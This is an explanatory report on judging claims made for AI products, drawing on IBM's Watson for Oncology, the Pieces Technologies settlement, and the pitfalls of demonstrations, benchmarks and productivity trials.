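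Ted Senator, who led the building of the money-laundering system, applies the history to large language models. He says researchers should be careful about their claims, because excitement about expert systems crowded out analysis of their limits. He adds that a business problem should determine the choice of technology, and that AI is often most useful as one component of a larger application. The rule-processing features of expert systems, for example, became part of database software. He also thinks expert systems often addressed too small a part of a job. He argues that a perfect diagnosis program would not have helped doctors much, because diagnosis takes up little of their work.

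Senator compares investment of about $1 billion in 1985 with more than $252 billion of corporate AI investment in 2024. He describes three ways a boom can end. In disillusionment, which he thinks happened to expert systems, the technology falls short of inflated expectations and funding disappears. In realism, people come to understand the technology's limits and the boom deflates slowly. In explosion, the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet did. He hopes for realism and thinks it is the most likely outcome, but he does not rule out explosion. AI has advanced a great deal since he wrote, which makes explosion harder to dismiss.

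His comparison is weakest on the problem that hurt the shell vendors most, which was that they sold an engine and left the customer to supply the knowledge. A language model comes with broad knowledge learned from text on the internet, so its buyer can get useful answers on the first day without hiring a knowledge engineer. But Senator points out that nobody has curated this knowledge, that some of it may be wrong, and that people can hardly examine it because it is spread over a vast number of numerical weights. When R1 made a mistake, its builders could find and read the rule responsible. A company that buys a language model usually cannot do anything similar, so it has to rely even more than Digital did on testing the product on new cases.

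## IBM's Watson for Oncology

Watson for Oncology was a program that recommended treatments for individual cancer patients. IBM began selling it to hospitals in about 2014. IBM advertised it as a machine that learned from vast amounts of medical data, but its recommendations came from a small group of specialists at one New York hospital. It therefore had many of the same difficulties as the expert systems of the 1980s. Most of the evidence for it consisted of concordance rates, which are how often a system's advice agrees with that of a chosen group of experts.

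### From quiz show to product

In February 2011 Watson, a question-answering system built by IBM, beat two human champions on the American television quiz *Jeopardy!*. *After 'Jeopardy!' win, IBM program steps out* (Robertson, 2011) reported that week that Columbia University Medical Center and the University of Maryland School of Medicine had already agreed to test it. These would be Watson's first tests outside the quiz and IBM's laboratories. On the day of that report, IBM and the speech-recognition company Nuance announced that they expected to have healthcare products on sale in 18 to 24 months (IBM, 2011).

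Watson's Jeopardy! victory is weak evidence that Watson for Oncology can recommend good cancer treatments. Each quiz clue has one correct answer that a judge can look up. But cancer specialists often disagree about the best treatment, and nobody can observe how a patient would have done on a different treatment.

In 2012 IBM made a deal with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a leading cancer hospital in New York, to train Watson in oncology. In February 2013, two years after Watson competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, the two announced their first commercial products with the health insurer WellPoint. Memorial Sloan Kettering's press release, *IBM Watson Hard At Work*, says Watson had "ingested" 600,000 pieces of medical evidence and two million pages of text. These numbers describe the material given to Watson and don't measure the quality of its advice.

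In June 2013 a WellPoint executive told an IBM conference that Memorial Sloan Kettering was already using Watson to treat lung and breast cancer patients, according to SiliconANGLE's *Watson in Healthcare Goes Live at Memorial Sloan-Kettering, WellPoint* (2013). The hospital later said the product was still in development in 2014.

### How it worked and who trained it

*IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a September 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT that Scientific American reprinted, describes how Jupiter Medical Center in Florida used the product. A nurse spent about 90 minutes a week typing in patients' details and then clicked "Ask Watson". The program listed possible treatments in green for "recommended", orange for "for consideration" and red for "not recommended", and supplied relevant medical articles. Hospitals paid between $200 and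 $1,000 per patient, depending on how many Watson products they bought.

Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering decided which treatments got which color. STAT's reporters watched three of them meet five IBM engineers to train the program on bladder cancer. The group had to choose a recommendation for patients whose cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. There was little evidence for any option, and one doctor said it was hard to know whether a treatment without evidence should be green. The program learned to reproduce the doctors' preferences and did not learn from patient survival.

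Watson searched the medical literature, but only to find support for a recommendation that its training had already determined. Taewoo Kang, a South Korean breast surgeon, said Watson sometimes recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy drug, for patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes, but cited a study of patients whose cancer had spread there.

Keeping Watson current was slow, a problem Stephen Polit had warned about with expert systems in the 1980s. Mark Kris, the hospital's lead trainer, said one conference presentation had changed the guidelines for every patient with metastatic lung cancer within a week. Updating Watson meant adding new literature and cases. After nearly six years of work, it covered seven types of cancer.

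A second investigation, STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018), revealed that by July 2017 the system had been trained on few cases, ranging from 635 for lung cancer to 106 for ovarian cancer. Doctors and engineers had made up the patients in these "synthetic" cases, and only one or two doctors had trained the system for each type of cancer.

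Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that it had started with real patients' records but that IBM found invented cases worked better. Old records show what doctors prescribed at the time, which may no longer be the best treatment. This is a reasonable argument for using invented cases to teach the program current practice, but they can't show whether it works for the patients who come into a clinic. Jonathan Chen of Stanford told STAT that he would want evidence that the invented cases resembled real ones.

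### What IBM told buyers

IBM's descriptions gave a different impression. A sales representative said Watson could identify "even new approaches" to cancer care. When asked whether relying on one hospital biased the advice, Deborah DiSanzo, the head of Watson Health, said the sheer amount of data removed any bias. IBM later said she had meant Watson in general. In 2018, months after the internal documents described the cases as synthetic, senior vice president John Kelly said Watson had taken in all of Memorial Sloan Kettering's historical patients and results.

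Some customers misunderstood what they had bought. A doctor at Jupiter told patients that using Watson was like "a worldwide consultation". The chief executive of a New Jersey hospital group that used a version of Watson believed the product's database held the most effective treatments from around the world. Someone who believes this will take a matching recommendation from Watson as strong confirmation of a treatment plan, when it means only that a few doctors in New York would probably have chosen the same plan.

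When STAT investigated in 2017, about three years after sales began, the only studies of the product were conference abstracts. In all but one, a paying customer did the research, IBM staff were among the authors, or both. None measured whether patients did better. IBM did not need a clinical trial to sell the product in the United States or South Korea, according to Yoon Sup Choi, a South Korean researcher and investor.

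Andrew Norden, a former deputy health chief at Watson Health, told STAT that nobody had run a randomized trial of parachutes either, because their value was obvious. The comparison doesn't suit Watson well, because a program that mostly suggests what the oncologist already had in mind can make only a small difference, which takes a careful study to detect.

### The concordance studies

Manipal Hospitals in India ran the best-known study. Its tumor board, specialists who meet to decide on difficult cases, had treated 638 breast cancer patients, and researchers entered the patients' details into Watson. IBM's *Putting Watson to the Test for Cancer Care*, published in December 2016, reported that Watson agreed with 73% of the board's original decisions. The board then reviewed cases again in light of current science, and agreement rose to 90%. IBM concluded that Watson had kept up with the science.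 The full paper, published in 2018, put the final figure at 93%.

The health informatics researcher Enrico Coiera (2018, in *Journal Review*) found a serious flaw in the second comparison. The board looked again only at the cases where it had disagreed with Watson, so agreement could rise but not fall. To get from 73% to 93%, about 127 of the roughly 172 disagreements had to become agreements. New evidence may well account for many of them. But if so many decisions had gone out of date, some of the 466 that originally matched Watson's probably had too, and nobody checked those.

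Coiera thinks only the 73% figure is trustworthy, and even that figure counts a match whenever Watson listed the board's choice as either "recommended" or "for consideration". Watson's recommended treatment matched the board's choice in 46% of cases. The study also left out four rarer types of breast cancer that Watson had not been trained on. Two doctors prepared the data by hand, and nobody tested whether they would have entered the same case in the same way.

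Agreement varied widely between groups of patients. The ASCO Post's *SABCS 2016* reports nearly 80% agreement for cancer that had not spread to other parts of the body and 45% for cancer that had. Agreement was 68% for triple-negative tumors, which have fewer treatment options, and 35% for HER2-negative ones. Both The ASCO Post and IBM present subgroup figures alongside the overall 90%, but groups at 80% and 45% cannot average 90%. If four-fifths of the patients were in the first group, the average would be 73%, so these two figures probably come from the first comparison, before the board reconsidered anything.

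In June 2017 IBM published a second post, *A Trusted Treatment Option from Watson*, with results for other cancers. At Manipal, Watson agreed with the board in 96% of lung, 93% of rectal and 81% of colon cancer cases. At Gil Medical Center in South Korea, agreement was 73% for high-risk colon cancer but 49% for certain gastric cancers. Ricci's *Studies show IBM Watson reaches mostly same cancer decisions as doctors* gives 43% for gastric cancer. IBM attributed the low agreement on gastric cancer to differences in treatment guidelines and available drugs.

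*A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) combined nine studies of 2,463 patients and reported overall agreement of 81.5%. That figure covers only eight of the studies, with 1,807 patients, because the ninth, a study of 656 Korean colon cancer patients, did not separate "for consideration" treatments from those that Watson advised against or did not list. All nine studies can be combined only if agreement is limited to "recommended" treatments, and it is then 52.7%.

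| Study | "Recommended" only | Adding "for consideration" | After the board reviewed disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipal, breast cancer (638 patients) | 46% | 73% | 93% |
| Meta-analysis, all cancers | 53% (2,463 patients) | 82% (1,807 patients) | – |
| Meta-analysis, gastric cancer (107 patients) | 30% | 58% | – |

In the seven studies that gave a full breakdown, nearly 10% of cases involved a treatment that doctors had chosen but Watson marked "not recommended", and another 6% involved one that Watson did not offer.

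One Chinese lung cancer study in the meta-analysis excluded 33 of its 182 patients because Watson did not support their cases. Agreement among the other 149 was 65.8%. Counting the excluded patients as disagreements would lower it to about 54%. That is a fair way to count if a hospital wants to know how often the program will be useful. But the researchers estimated that agreement would have reached 93.2% if Watson had offered two alternative treatments used in China, which supports IBM's argument that differences in local practice caused much of the disagreement.

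### Agreement, correctness and benefit

High concordance need not mean good advice. Suppose a tumor board chooses the best available treatment in 80% of cases. A program that always chose the best treatment would score only 80% for concordance, while one that copied the board would score 100% without improving any decision. Even Emani, Rui and colleagues, in *Physicians' Perceptions of and Satisfaction With Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Treatment*, a 2022 review funded by IBM Watson Health, accept that concordance studies do not measure accuracy. But the trade publication Healthcare Weekly described the rise from 73% to 93% at Manipal as a rise in Watson's "accuracy rate".

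Counting "for consideration" treatments makes a high score even easier to get. If six treatments are plausible and a program picks one at random as "recommended" and three more as "for consideration", its list will include the doctors' choice two-thirds of the time. Coiera could not tell from the Manipal paper how long Watson's lists were. He suggested reporting how far down the list the doctors' choice typically appeared.

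IBM also interpreted the results so that none of them counted against the product. It took high agreement as evidence that Watson was good. When agreement was low for metastatic breast cancer, the company wrote that "Watson wasn't wrong" and that doctors had often overridden sound advice because of a patient's circumstances. When agreement was low in South Korea, IBM wrote that Watson's options could still be valuable to the doctors there. Each explanation may be true, but a study is a weak test if the seller interprets every outcome favorably.

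Low agreement can still show a hospital that a program is a poor fit for how its doctors work, even though it can't show who is right. Oncologists at a Danish hospital found that they agreed with Watson in only about 33% of cases, and they thought it gave too much weight to American studies. The hospital decided not to buy it.

Adapting Watson to local practice would have raised its agreement with local doctors, but would also have removed part of the reason to buy it. Bumrungrad International Hospital in Thailand followed Japanese guidelines for gastric cancer. The manager of its Watson program said doctors saw little point in teaching the system their own treatments and then having it recommend those treatments to them.

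Better evidence in Watson's favor comes from Emani and colleagues, who describe an Indian tumor board that changed its decision in 136 of 1,000 cases after seeing Watson's information. In 55% of those cases, Watson had supplied recent evidence about newer treatments. This suggests that the program gave specialists useful information they didn't have. The study doesn't establish that the 136 patients did better, which would take a trial that measured outcomes.

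Speed was the other main selling point, but published accounts of it conflict. The ASCO Post reports that Watson took a median of 40 seconds per case at Manipal, while the manual process took 20 minutes at first and 12 with practice. According to Emani and colleagues, staff spent those 12 to 20 minutes collecting and entering data for Watson. If so, the 40 seconds added to the manual work instead of replacing it.

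Watson may have been most useful in hospitals without cancer specialists. One such hospital, in Mongolia, followed its suggestions nearly 100% of the time. Patients there would otherwise have depended on generalists with little or no cancer training, so even imperfect advice could have been a big improvement. But these generalists were also the least able to recognize a bad recommendation, and the studies at hospitals with expert boards had not tested the program's use without specialists.

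### The internal documents

In 2018, STAT obtained slides that Norden had presented to Watson Health's managers in June and July 2017, shortly before he left the company. The slides described Watson's recommendations as "often inaccurate" and included several unsafe examples. In one case, Watson recommended chemotherapy with bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and signs of severe bleeding. Bevacizumab's label warns that the drug can cause fatal bleeding and that patients with serious bleeding should not receive it.

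The slides also included complaints from customers, among them a doctor at Jupiter who called the product "a piece of s—". The doctor said the hospital had bought it "for marketing" and in the hope that IBM would achieve its vision, but could not use it for most cases. Hospitals that buy a product partly for marketing have little reason to publicize its faults. Jupiter was also one of IBM's showcases, and the company's June 2017 post included a photograph of the hospital's tumor board reviewing cases with Watson.

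In a presentation that same month, Norden told managers that the design of IBM's concordance studies made an unfavorable result unlikely. He wrote that sophisticated customers would want evidence that Watson saved money, improved quality or helped doctors follow guidelines, and that the current system was unlikely to do any of these. But he called a rigorous study "a very high-risk endeavor" that could embarrass IBM and seriously harm its business.

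Running a trial became riskier for IBM as sales grew. IBM had promised healthcare products in 2011, before anyone had tested Watson in a hospital, and it began selling Watson for Oncology when the program covered only a handful of cancers. A disappointing trial before the launch would mainly have caused a delay. By June 2017, 55 organizations were using Watson, and a bad result could have driven away existing customers as well as new ones. IBM's total revenue had also fallen for 21 quarters in a row, and it was relying on Watson for growth. Concordance studies were much safer, because a high score made both the program and the hospital's doctors look good. They could also use old records and did not have to follow patients for years.

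Norden suggested training Watson on more cases, with statisticians setting the minimum number. His alternative was to base its advice on each country's standard guidelines and show Memorial Sloan Kettering's own preferences separately. STAT saw only portions of the slides and could not tell whether IBM had adopted either suggestion.

### IBM's replies

IBM responded to STAT's 2017 investigation the same day with a web page called "Watson and Cancer: Get the Facts", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM publishes 'Get the Facts' webpage after STAT investigation*. IBM had told STAT that hospitals could customize the system for local practices, drug availability and cost, and that an international group was advising it. Memorial Sloan Kettering said that the literature it supplied to Watson included European journals.

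In 2018 IBM said that it had improved the product through customer feedback, new evidence and new treatments. It had issued 11 software releases in the previous year, which added national guidelines for cancers "ranging from colon to liver". The product now covered 13 cancers, and 230 hospitals used it. An IBM spokesperson told Gizmodo that the product had supported the care of more than 84,000 patients. The new guidelines addressed one of the main complaints in the slides, which described the product as it was a year earlier.

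The figures for hospitals and patients are less clear. That August, in a reply to The Wall Street Journal reprinted in Healthcare Innovation's *IBM pushes back on negative Watson Health stories*, Kelly gave the same figures, 230 organizations and 84,000 patients, as totals for three products. The other two matched patients to clinical trials and analyzed tumor genetics, so Watson for Oncology's own numbers may have been considerably lower. Usage is also a weak measure of quality when buyers cannot easily judge the advice. The share of hospitals that renewed their contracts would have been more informative.

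The Journal had reported that Watson's cancer tools had had limited impact on patients, and that more than a dozen partners and clients had stopped or reduced their cancer projects with Watson. A dozen is not many compared with 230. An adviser from Columbia, one of the two institutions that had signed up in 2011, had withdrawn because he was disappointed with IBM's direction, according to a passage quoted in *IBM Has a Watson Dilemma* (pbokelly, 2018). Kelly replied that peer-reviewed research and doctors' feedback had repeatedly shown that Watson helped oncologists make better decisions. But his two specific examples concerned the genetics product: a contract extension with the Department of Veterans Affairs and a study that found new treatable mutations in 32% of patients.

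Some observers thought the criticism had gone too far. Selanikio, in *The Shaming of Watson*, called the results "undeniably promising" and some of STAT's complaints silly.

### Harm to patients

No published evidence shows that Watson for Oncology harmed a patient. Memorial Sloan Kettering believed that the bevacizumab recommendation came from system testing and did not concern a real person. STAT wrote only that the documents did not mention harm. Others turned this into a stronger claim. Morris (2018) wrote in *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* that no patients were harmed, and Healthcare Dive wrote that none had died.

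Concordance studies could not have shown this, because they did not follow what happened to patients. Cancer patients often die even with the best care, so one bad recommendation would be hard to spot without a comparison group. IBM and Memorial Sloan Kettering both stressed that doctors made the final decision, which was a real safeguard at hospitals with oncologists but a weak one in Mongolia.

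### How the business ended

In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell data and analytics products from Watson Health to the investment firm Francisco Partners. The price was reportedly more than $1 billion, and the deal excluded the core Watson technology, according to *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm* (Ridley, 2022). Francisco Partners (2022) did not name Watson for Oncology among the products in its announcement. MM+M reported that Watson Health had been bringing in nearly $1 billion in revenue without making a profit.

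Robert Wachter, who chaired the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, said that IBM had come in with "marketing first, product second". David Howard, a health policy professor at Emory University, disputed IBM's premise that doctors needed Watson because they could not read the thousands of papers published every year. He told HealthNewsReview.org, in remarks quoted by Dark Daily, that the real problem was too little information, because only a handful of those papers reported high-quality randomized trials. The bladder cancer session supports his view. The doctors there were struggling to choose a color because nobody had run the trial they needed, and a faster literature search would not have helped them.

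## Reading a vendor's claim and the evidence for it

The hospital executive who believed that Watson held the most effective cancer treatments from around the world had misunderstood the product, and a study of its performance would not have corrected the mistake. Buyers can guard against such mistakes by rewriting a vendor's claim as a statement that a test could prove false before looking at the evidence. Otherwise they can easily mistake a good result on one question for an answer to another, as some people did when they read Watson's concordance as accuracy.

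### Rewriting the claim

A testable claim specifies six things:

1. The task: what goes into the product, what comes out, and where its job ends. "Summarizes patient records" could mean drafting a discharge letter or listing what changed overnight.
2. The cases: which patients, documents or vehicles the figure covers, and which ones the vendor left out.
3. The product version, including the settings that the vendor used in its test.
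4. The measure: what counts as an error, who decides, and what the vendor divides the number of errors by.
5. The comparison: how well the buyer's staff or current software does the same task.
6. The human help: who prepares the input, and whether anyone corrects the output before it counts.

The buyer writes one sentence with a blank for each item, fills in what it can from the vendor's documents and asks the vendor to fill in the rest. A blank left empty usually means that nobody has measured the product on that point or that the vendor would rather not share the result. If most of the blanks stay empty, the claim is close to puffery, even if it includes a precise figure.

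Settings belong on the list because the same AI model can now spend very different amounts of time and money on a question, and the best scores often come from the slowest and most expensive setting. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports measurements of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The model came first on the firm's index, scoring 65, but each task took an average of 45 minutes and cost an average of $26.54, and the model took more than four minutes to begin answering. An office that sent it 200 such tasks a day would pay about $5,300 daily. If a vendor quotes this score for a product that answers customers within seconds, the product almost certainly uses a different configuration from the one that earned the score.

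### Pieces Technologies' error rate

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells a program that drafts summaries of hospital patients' condition and treatment from their electronic records. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000. The two limits are equal, and a hospital could not tell from the words "critical" and "severe" how the categories differ.

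The table shows one way of rewriting the claim. The entries are invented, and Pieces may have had other choices in mind.

| Item | A testable version | Why the choice matters |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Draft a daily summary of a patient's condition and treatment | A shorter summary has fewer places for an error |
| Cases | Every adult inpatient at the buying hospital in a given month | Long stays with thick records are harder than overnight ones |
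| Version | The release and settings that the hospital will use | An update can raise or lower the error rate |
| Measure | Share of summaries with at least one statement that the record does not support and that two doctors independently judge could cause serious harm | Dividing by statements instead of summaries gives a much lower rate |
| Comparison | Summaries by the hospital's own staff, under the same rules | Staff make errors too, so even a much higher rate might be an improvement |
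| Human help | None before scoring | If clinicians correct the drafts first, the rate partly measures the clinicians |

The largest difference here comes from whether the error rate is per summary or per statement. Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries by the time of the settlement. At 1 severe error per 100,000 summaries, there would be about 54 severe errors. But if the company meant 1 per 100,000 statements, and a typical summary contains 20 statements, there would be about 1,080, or one for every 5,000 summaries.

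Suppose the rate is per summary. To support the claim, someone has to check a large number of summaries and find almost no severe errors. If the true rate is *p* and errors are independent, the chance of finding none in *n* summaries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a rate of exactly 1 in 100,000, this chance falls to 5% when

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.00001) ≈ 299,600

To support a claim of less than one severe error per 100,000 summaries at 95% confidence, a vendor needs about 300,000 checked summaries with no severe errors. If the check finds one error, the number needed rises to about 474,000, and with two it rises to about 630,000. For small rates, dividing three by the claimed rate gives the approximate number of error-free outputs needed, so 300 support a claim of less than 1% and 3,000 support a claim of less than 0.1%.

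At five minutes per summary, checking 300,000 would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work for one person. Pieces had generated 18 times as many summaries as it needed, but a summary counts as evidence only if somebody has compared it with the patient's record. Complaints from hospital staff might partly replace such checks. If staff noticed and reported one severe error in ten, 3 million summaries without a report would be as informative as 300,000 clean checks. But to find out whether staff report one in ten, someone would have to check a sample of summaries with known errors and see how many the staff had reported.

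A hospital can find strong evidence against a vendor's claim that fewer than 1 in 100,000 summaries contain a severe error by checking far fewer summaries than the vendor would need to support it. If the claim is true, the chance of any severe error in the first 1,000 summaries is less than 1%, so finding one is good reason to doubt the claim, provided that the hospital and the vendor define "severe" the same way. Finding none shows only that the rate is probably below 0.3%, which is 300 times the advertised limit.

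### The Texas settlement

Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton investigated Pieces under the state's consumer protection law and announced a settlement in 2024. At least four major Texas hospitals were using the company's product. The Paxton office's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* accuses the company of "false and misleading statements" about accuracy and safety. The office was more cautious about the advertised rates, which it called "likely inaccurate".

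Pieces paid no financial penalty. For five years, if it advertises its generative AI with a metric, it must clearly disclose what the metric means and how Pieces calculated it, according to Quarles' *Texas attorney general obtains settlement of alleged false and misleading statements*. Fox's *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company* reports that Pieces can hire an independent auditor instead. Pieces must also tell customers how to use its products and about known or reasonably knowable risks to patients. These disclosures would help a hospital fill in the blank for the measure and some of the other blanks.

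Pieces denied wrongdoing and said it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. It told HIPAA Journal that it had signed the agreement "to demonstrate leadership, transparency, and collaboration", and that the attorney general could end it after one year if the company asked. It also said that Paxton's press release misrepresented the agreement. According to Pieces, the industry lacked a way to classify hallucinations by risk, and the company had been working on one.

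Fierce Healthcare's account includes no count of checked summaries from either side. An outsider would need that count, as well as the number of severe errors and the rules for judging them, to tell whether the advertised rate was true. The settlement is good evidence that the claim was hard to interpret, but weak evidence that the product was unsafe.

### Demonstrations

Most buyers first see a product in a demonstration. The demonstration is good evidence that the product can do something at least once, but buyers can learn little from it about how often the product will succeed.

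The vendor usually selects the cases and knows which inputs the product handles well. A buyer new to the subject may not realize that the selected cases are the easy ones. For example, R1's first audience at Digital saw it configure only simple orders.

A vendor can also script the demonstration. Its engineers try the chosen inputs beforehand, adjust the product's instructions and avoid any wording that produces poor results. The product's work in the demonstration is real, but its makers have already helped it solve the problem. A customer who words the same request differently may get a worse answer.

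The vendor can also edit a recording to remove failed attempts, long pauses and moments when an employee stepped in. If a product completes each step of a five-step task correctly 80% of the time, it will get through the whole task about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A vendor that films ten attempts would then have a 98% chance of getting at least one perfect recording. Viewers of that recording could easily suppose that the product almost never fails.

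Most demonstrations are too short to establish reliability. If a buyer draws ten cases at random and the product handles all ten correctly, its failure rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. A product that fails 26% of the time would pass all ten cases in about one demonstration out of 20, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 flawless runs, and few sales meetings are long enough for that many.

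A buyer can learn a lot from a live demonstration by supplying the inputs on the spot and asking the vendor to run each one several times. If the demonstration is recorded, the buyer can ask how many attempts the vendor made, where it cut the video and what people did off camera.

### Benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. It usually has hundreds or thousands of tasks, and anyone can give the same ones to rival products, so it is generally much better evidence than a demonstration. But a benchmark score can still be much higher than performance in use, for three main reasons.

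Leakage can inflate a model's benchmark score. Benchmark questions often end up on the public internet, and AI companies train their models on text from the internet, so a model may have seen the questions before the test, perhaps with the answers. Suppose 300 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions have leaked. A model that answers all of those correctly and 60% of the others will score 72%, although a customer with new questions should expect 60%. This can happen without anyone meaning to cheat. Buyers should ask when the questions became public and when the model's training ended, and give more weight to results on questions that the model's makers have never had.

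Vendors can also report the best of many attempts. A vendor might test 20 versions of a product on the same 200 questions and publish the highest score. If all 20 have a true accuracy of 70% and their errors are unrelated, luck alone will typically lift the best score to about 76%. Retesting the winning version on new questions corrects for this.

Vendors can also give a system several tries at each question and count it as solved if any of them succeeds. A system that is right 70% of the time will be right at least once in five independent tries 99.8% of the time (1 − 0.3⁵) and right all five times 17% of the time (0.7⁵). A vendor could truthfully describe this system as solving 70%, 99.8% or 17% of the questions.

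The right figure depends on the work. One success in five tries may be enough for a programmer with an automatic test that reliably recognizes a correct program. A nurse reading a summary of a patient's record has no such test and usually sees only one draft, so the relevant figure is 70%. For a company that wants to run a process unattended, the 17% may be relevant.

These percentages assume that each try is independent. At the other extreme, if a system always succeeded on the same 70% of questions and always failed on the rest, all three figures would be 70%. Buyers would much prefer this second system, because they could learn which questions not to give it. An ordinary accuracy score is the same for both systems, so a buyer has to try each question several times to tell them apart.

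#### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference in 18 AI models. The researchers, who work at Google, wrote 544 short questions that most people can answer easily. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four close variants.

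On a single try, the five best models answered between 96% and 98% of questions correctly. The researchers also grouped each question with its variants into a family, which a model passed only if it was right on every repeat of every variant. The same five models passed 85.8% of families on average, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%, although each got at least one correct answer in every family. The gap was much wider for some smaller models, and the least consistent one passed only 18.6% of families.

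Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason helped far less with pictures than with text. Buyers who work with forms, charts or photographs should therefore be warier of a high general score than buyers who work only with text.

To limit leakage, Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions and released only about a fifth of them, so other developers can't easily train on the rest. But they chose the questions in a way that makes failure more common than in everyday use. They kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four tries and a failure would look absurd. The 85.8% is therefore not an estimate of how consistently these models handle ordinary easy questions, but it does show buyers that a score of 97% may hide a good deal of inconsistency. The test also used single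 questions, whereas many products now work through long chains of steps, where one early error can spoil everything that follows.

#### Tasks unlike the buyer's

The third reason is that benchmark tasks may differ from the buyer's work. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, points out that benchmarks may cover only a small part of the tasks people care about, particularly those that are easy to grade. Much office work is hard to grade. To write a good memo, for example, an employee has to consider who will read it and what the company tried last year, and two managers may disagree about whether the memo succeeded.

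*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a more realistic test. The research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work and judged the results by the standard it sets for employees. None met it, including the two that led Epoch's index of general capabilities. One employer's standard is a narrow basis for judgment, and a product can be worth buying without matching an employee. But Epoch knew exactly what it wanted from each task, while the maker of a general benchmark cannot know what a particular buyer wants.

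Some benchmark figures are easy to misread even when the tasks are suitable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models now have "time horizons" of up to 27 hours on a set of hard tasks with checkable answers. The best model, in other words, completes half of the tasks that would take a skilled person about 27 hours. This is an impressive result, but it doesn't mean that the model can reliably do three days' work, as a buyer might suppose.

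Benchmark results also go out of date, and old ones usually understate what the current product can do. Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, a roughly tenfold increase in a year. Rejecting a product because of a test from last year may be as big a mistake as believing the advertisement.

### An independent test of legal research tools

The 2024 Stanford study of legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters is too old to guide a purchase today, but its design is still a good model for testing a vendor's claims.

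Magesh and colleagues tested the named products that lawyers could buy, not just the language models behind them. They preregistered their questions, meaning they publicly fixed the list before running the test, so they could not later add questions that would embarrass the vendors or drop ones that the tools answered well. The results exclude two examples from the paper that they had tried before building the list. People read every answer and checked it against the legal sources.

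The researchers also measured accuracy and hallucination separately. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, a Thomson Reuters product, was accurate 42% of the time and hallucinated about 33% of the time. The remaining quarter of its answers were neither accurate nor hallucinated, for example because they were incomplete. A lawyer needs both figures because a vendor could reduce hallucination to zero by making its product refuse every question.

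Vendors had grounds to object. LexisNexis's promise covered only linked citations, so the company could keep it even if its tool did badly in the study. The researchers had also designed their questions partly to expose weaknesses, so the tools may make fewer errors on the questions lawyers typically ask. The study used about 200 questions, so its results are also subject to some sampling error. The lowest hallucination rate, 17%, is compatible with a true rate of roughly 12% to 23%, and the highest, 33%, with roughly 27% to 40%.

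These objections weaken the study as an estimate of deployed performance. They matter much less to its test of a general promise of answers without hallucination. That test was decisive because a single false answer refutes such a promise. If a vendor had claimed a 15% error rate on a typical firm's questions, the same 200 questions would have been weak evidence for or against it.

### What users report

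Vendors often quote satisfied customers. Users know things a benchmark can't measure, such as whether a product fits the way they work, but they are bad at judging how much time it saves them.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested this in a randomized trial for METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen software developers completed 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or prohibit AI tools. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

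Before they started, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer with AI. A vendor could therefore have quoted these 16 experienced developers on a time saving that the measurements did not show.

The size of the slowdown was uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust lesson than "AI slows down developers", which it suspected might not hold in general. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024) supports that caution. It reports a trial inside one company in which developers who used AI were about 21% faster. The company builds such tools, so it had an interest in the result, but the trial was randomized. Both results could be right, since METR's developers knew their projects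 extremely well, which probably left the AI less to add.

### METR's later results

METR started a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks in total.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
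|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates point to a speedup, but both intervals include zero. METR (2026) thinks the estimates are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, although METR paid $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. Another developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

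METR's trial lost many of the people and tasks that AI probably helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour, which may have driven away more people. Timing also became less reliable because some developers ran several AI agents at once or did unrelated work while they waited.

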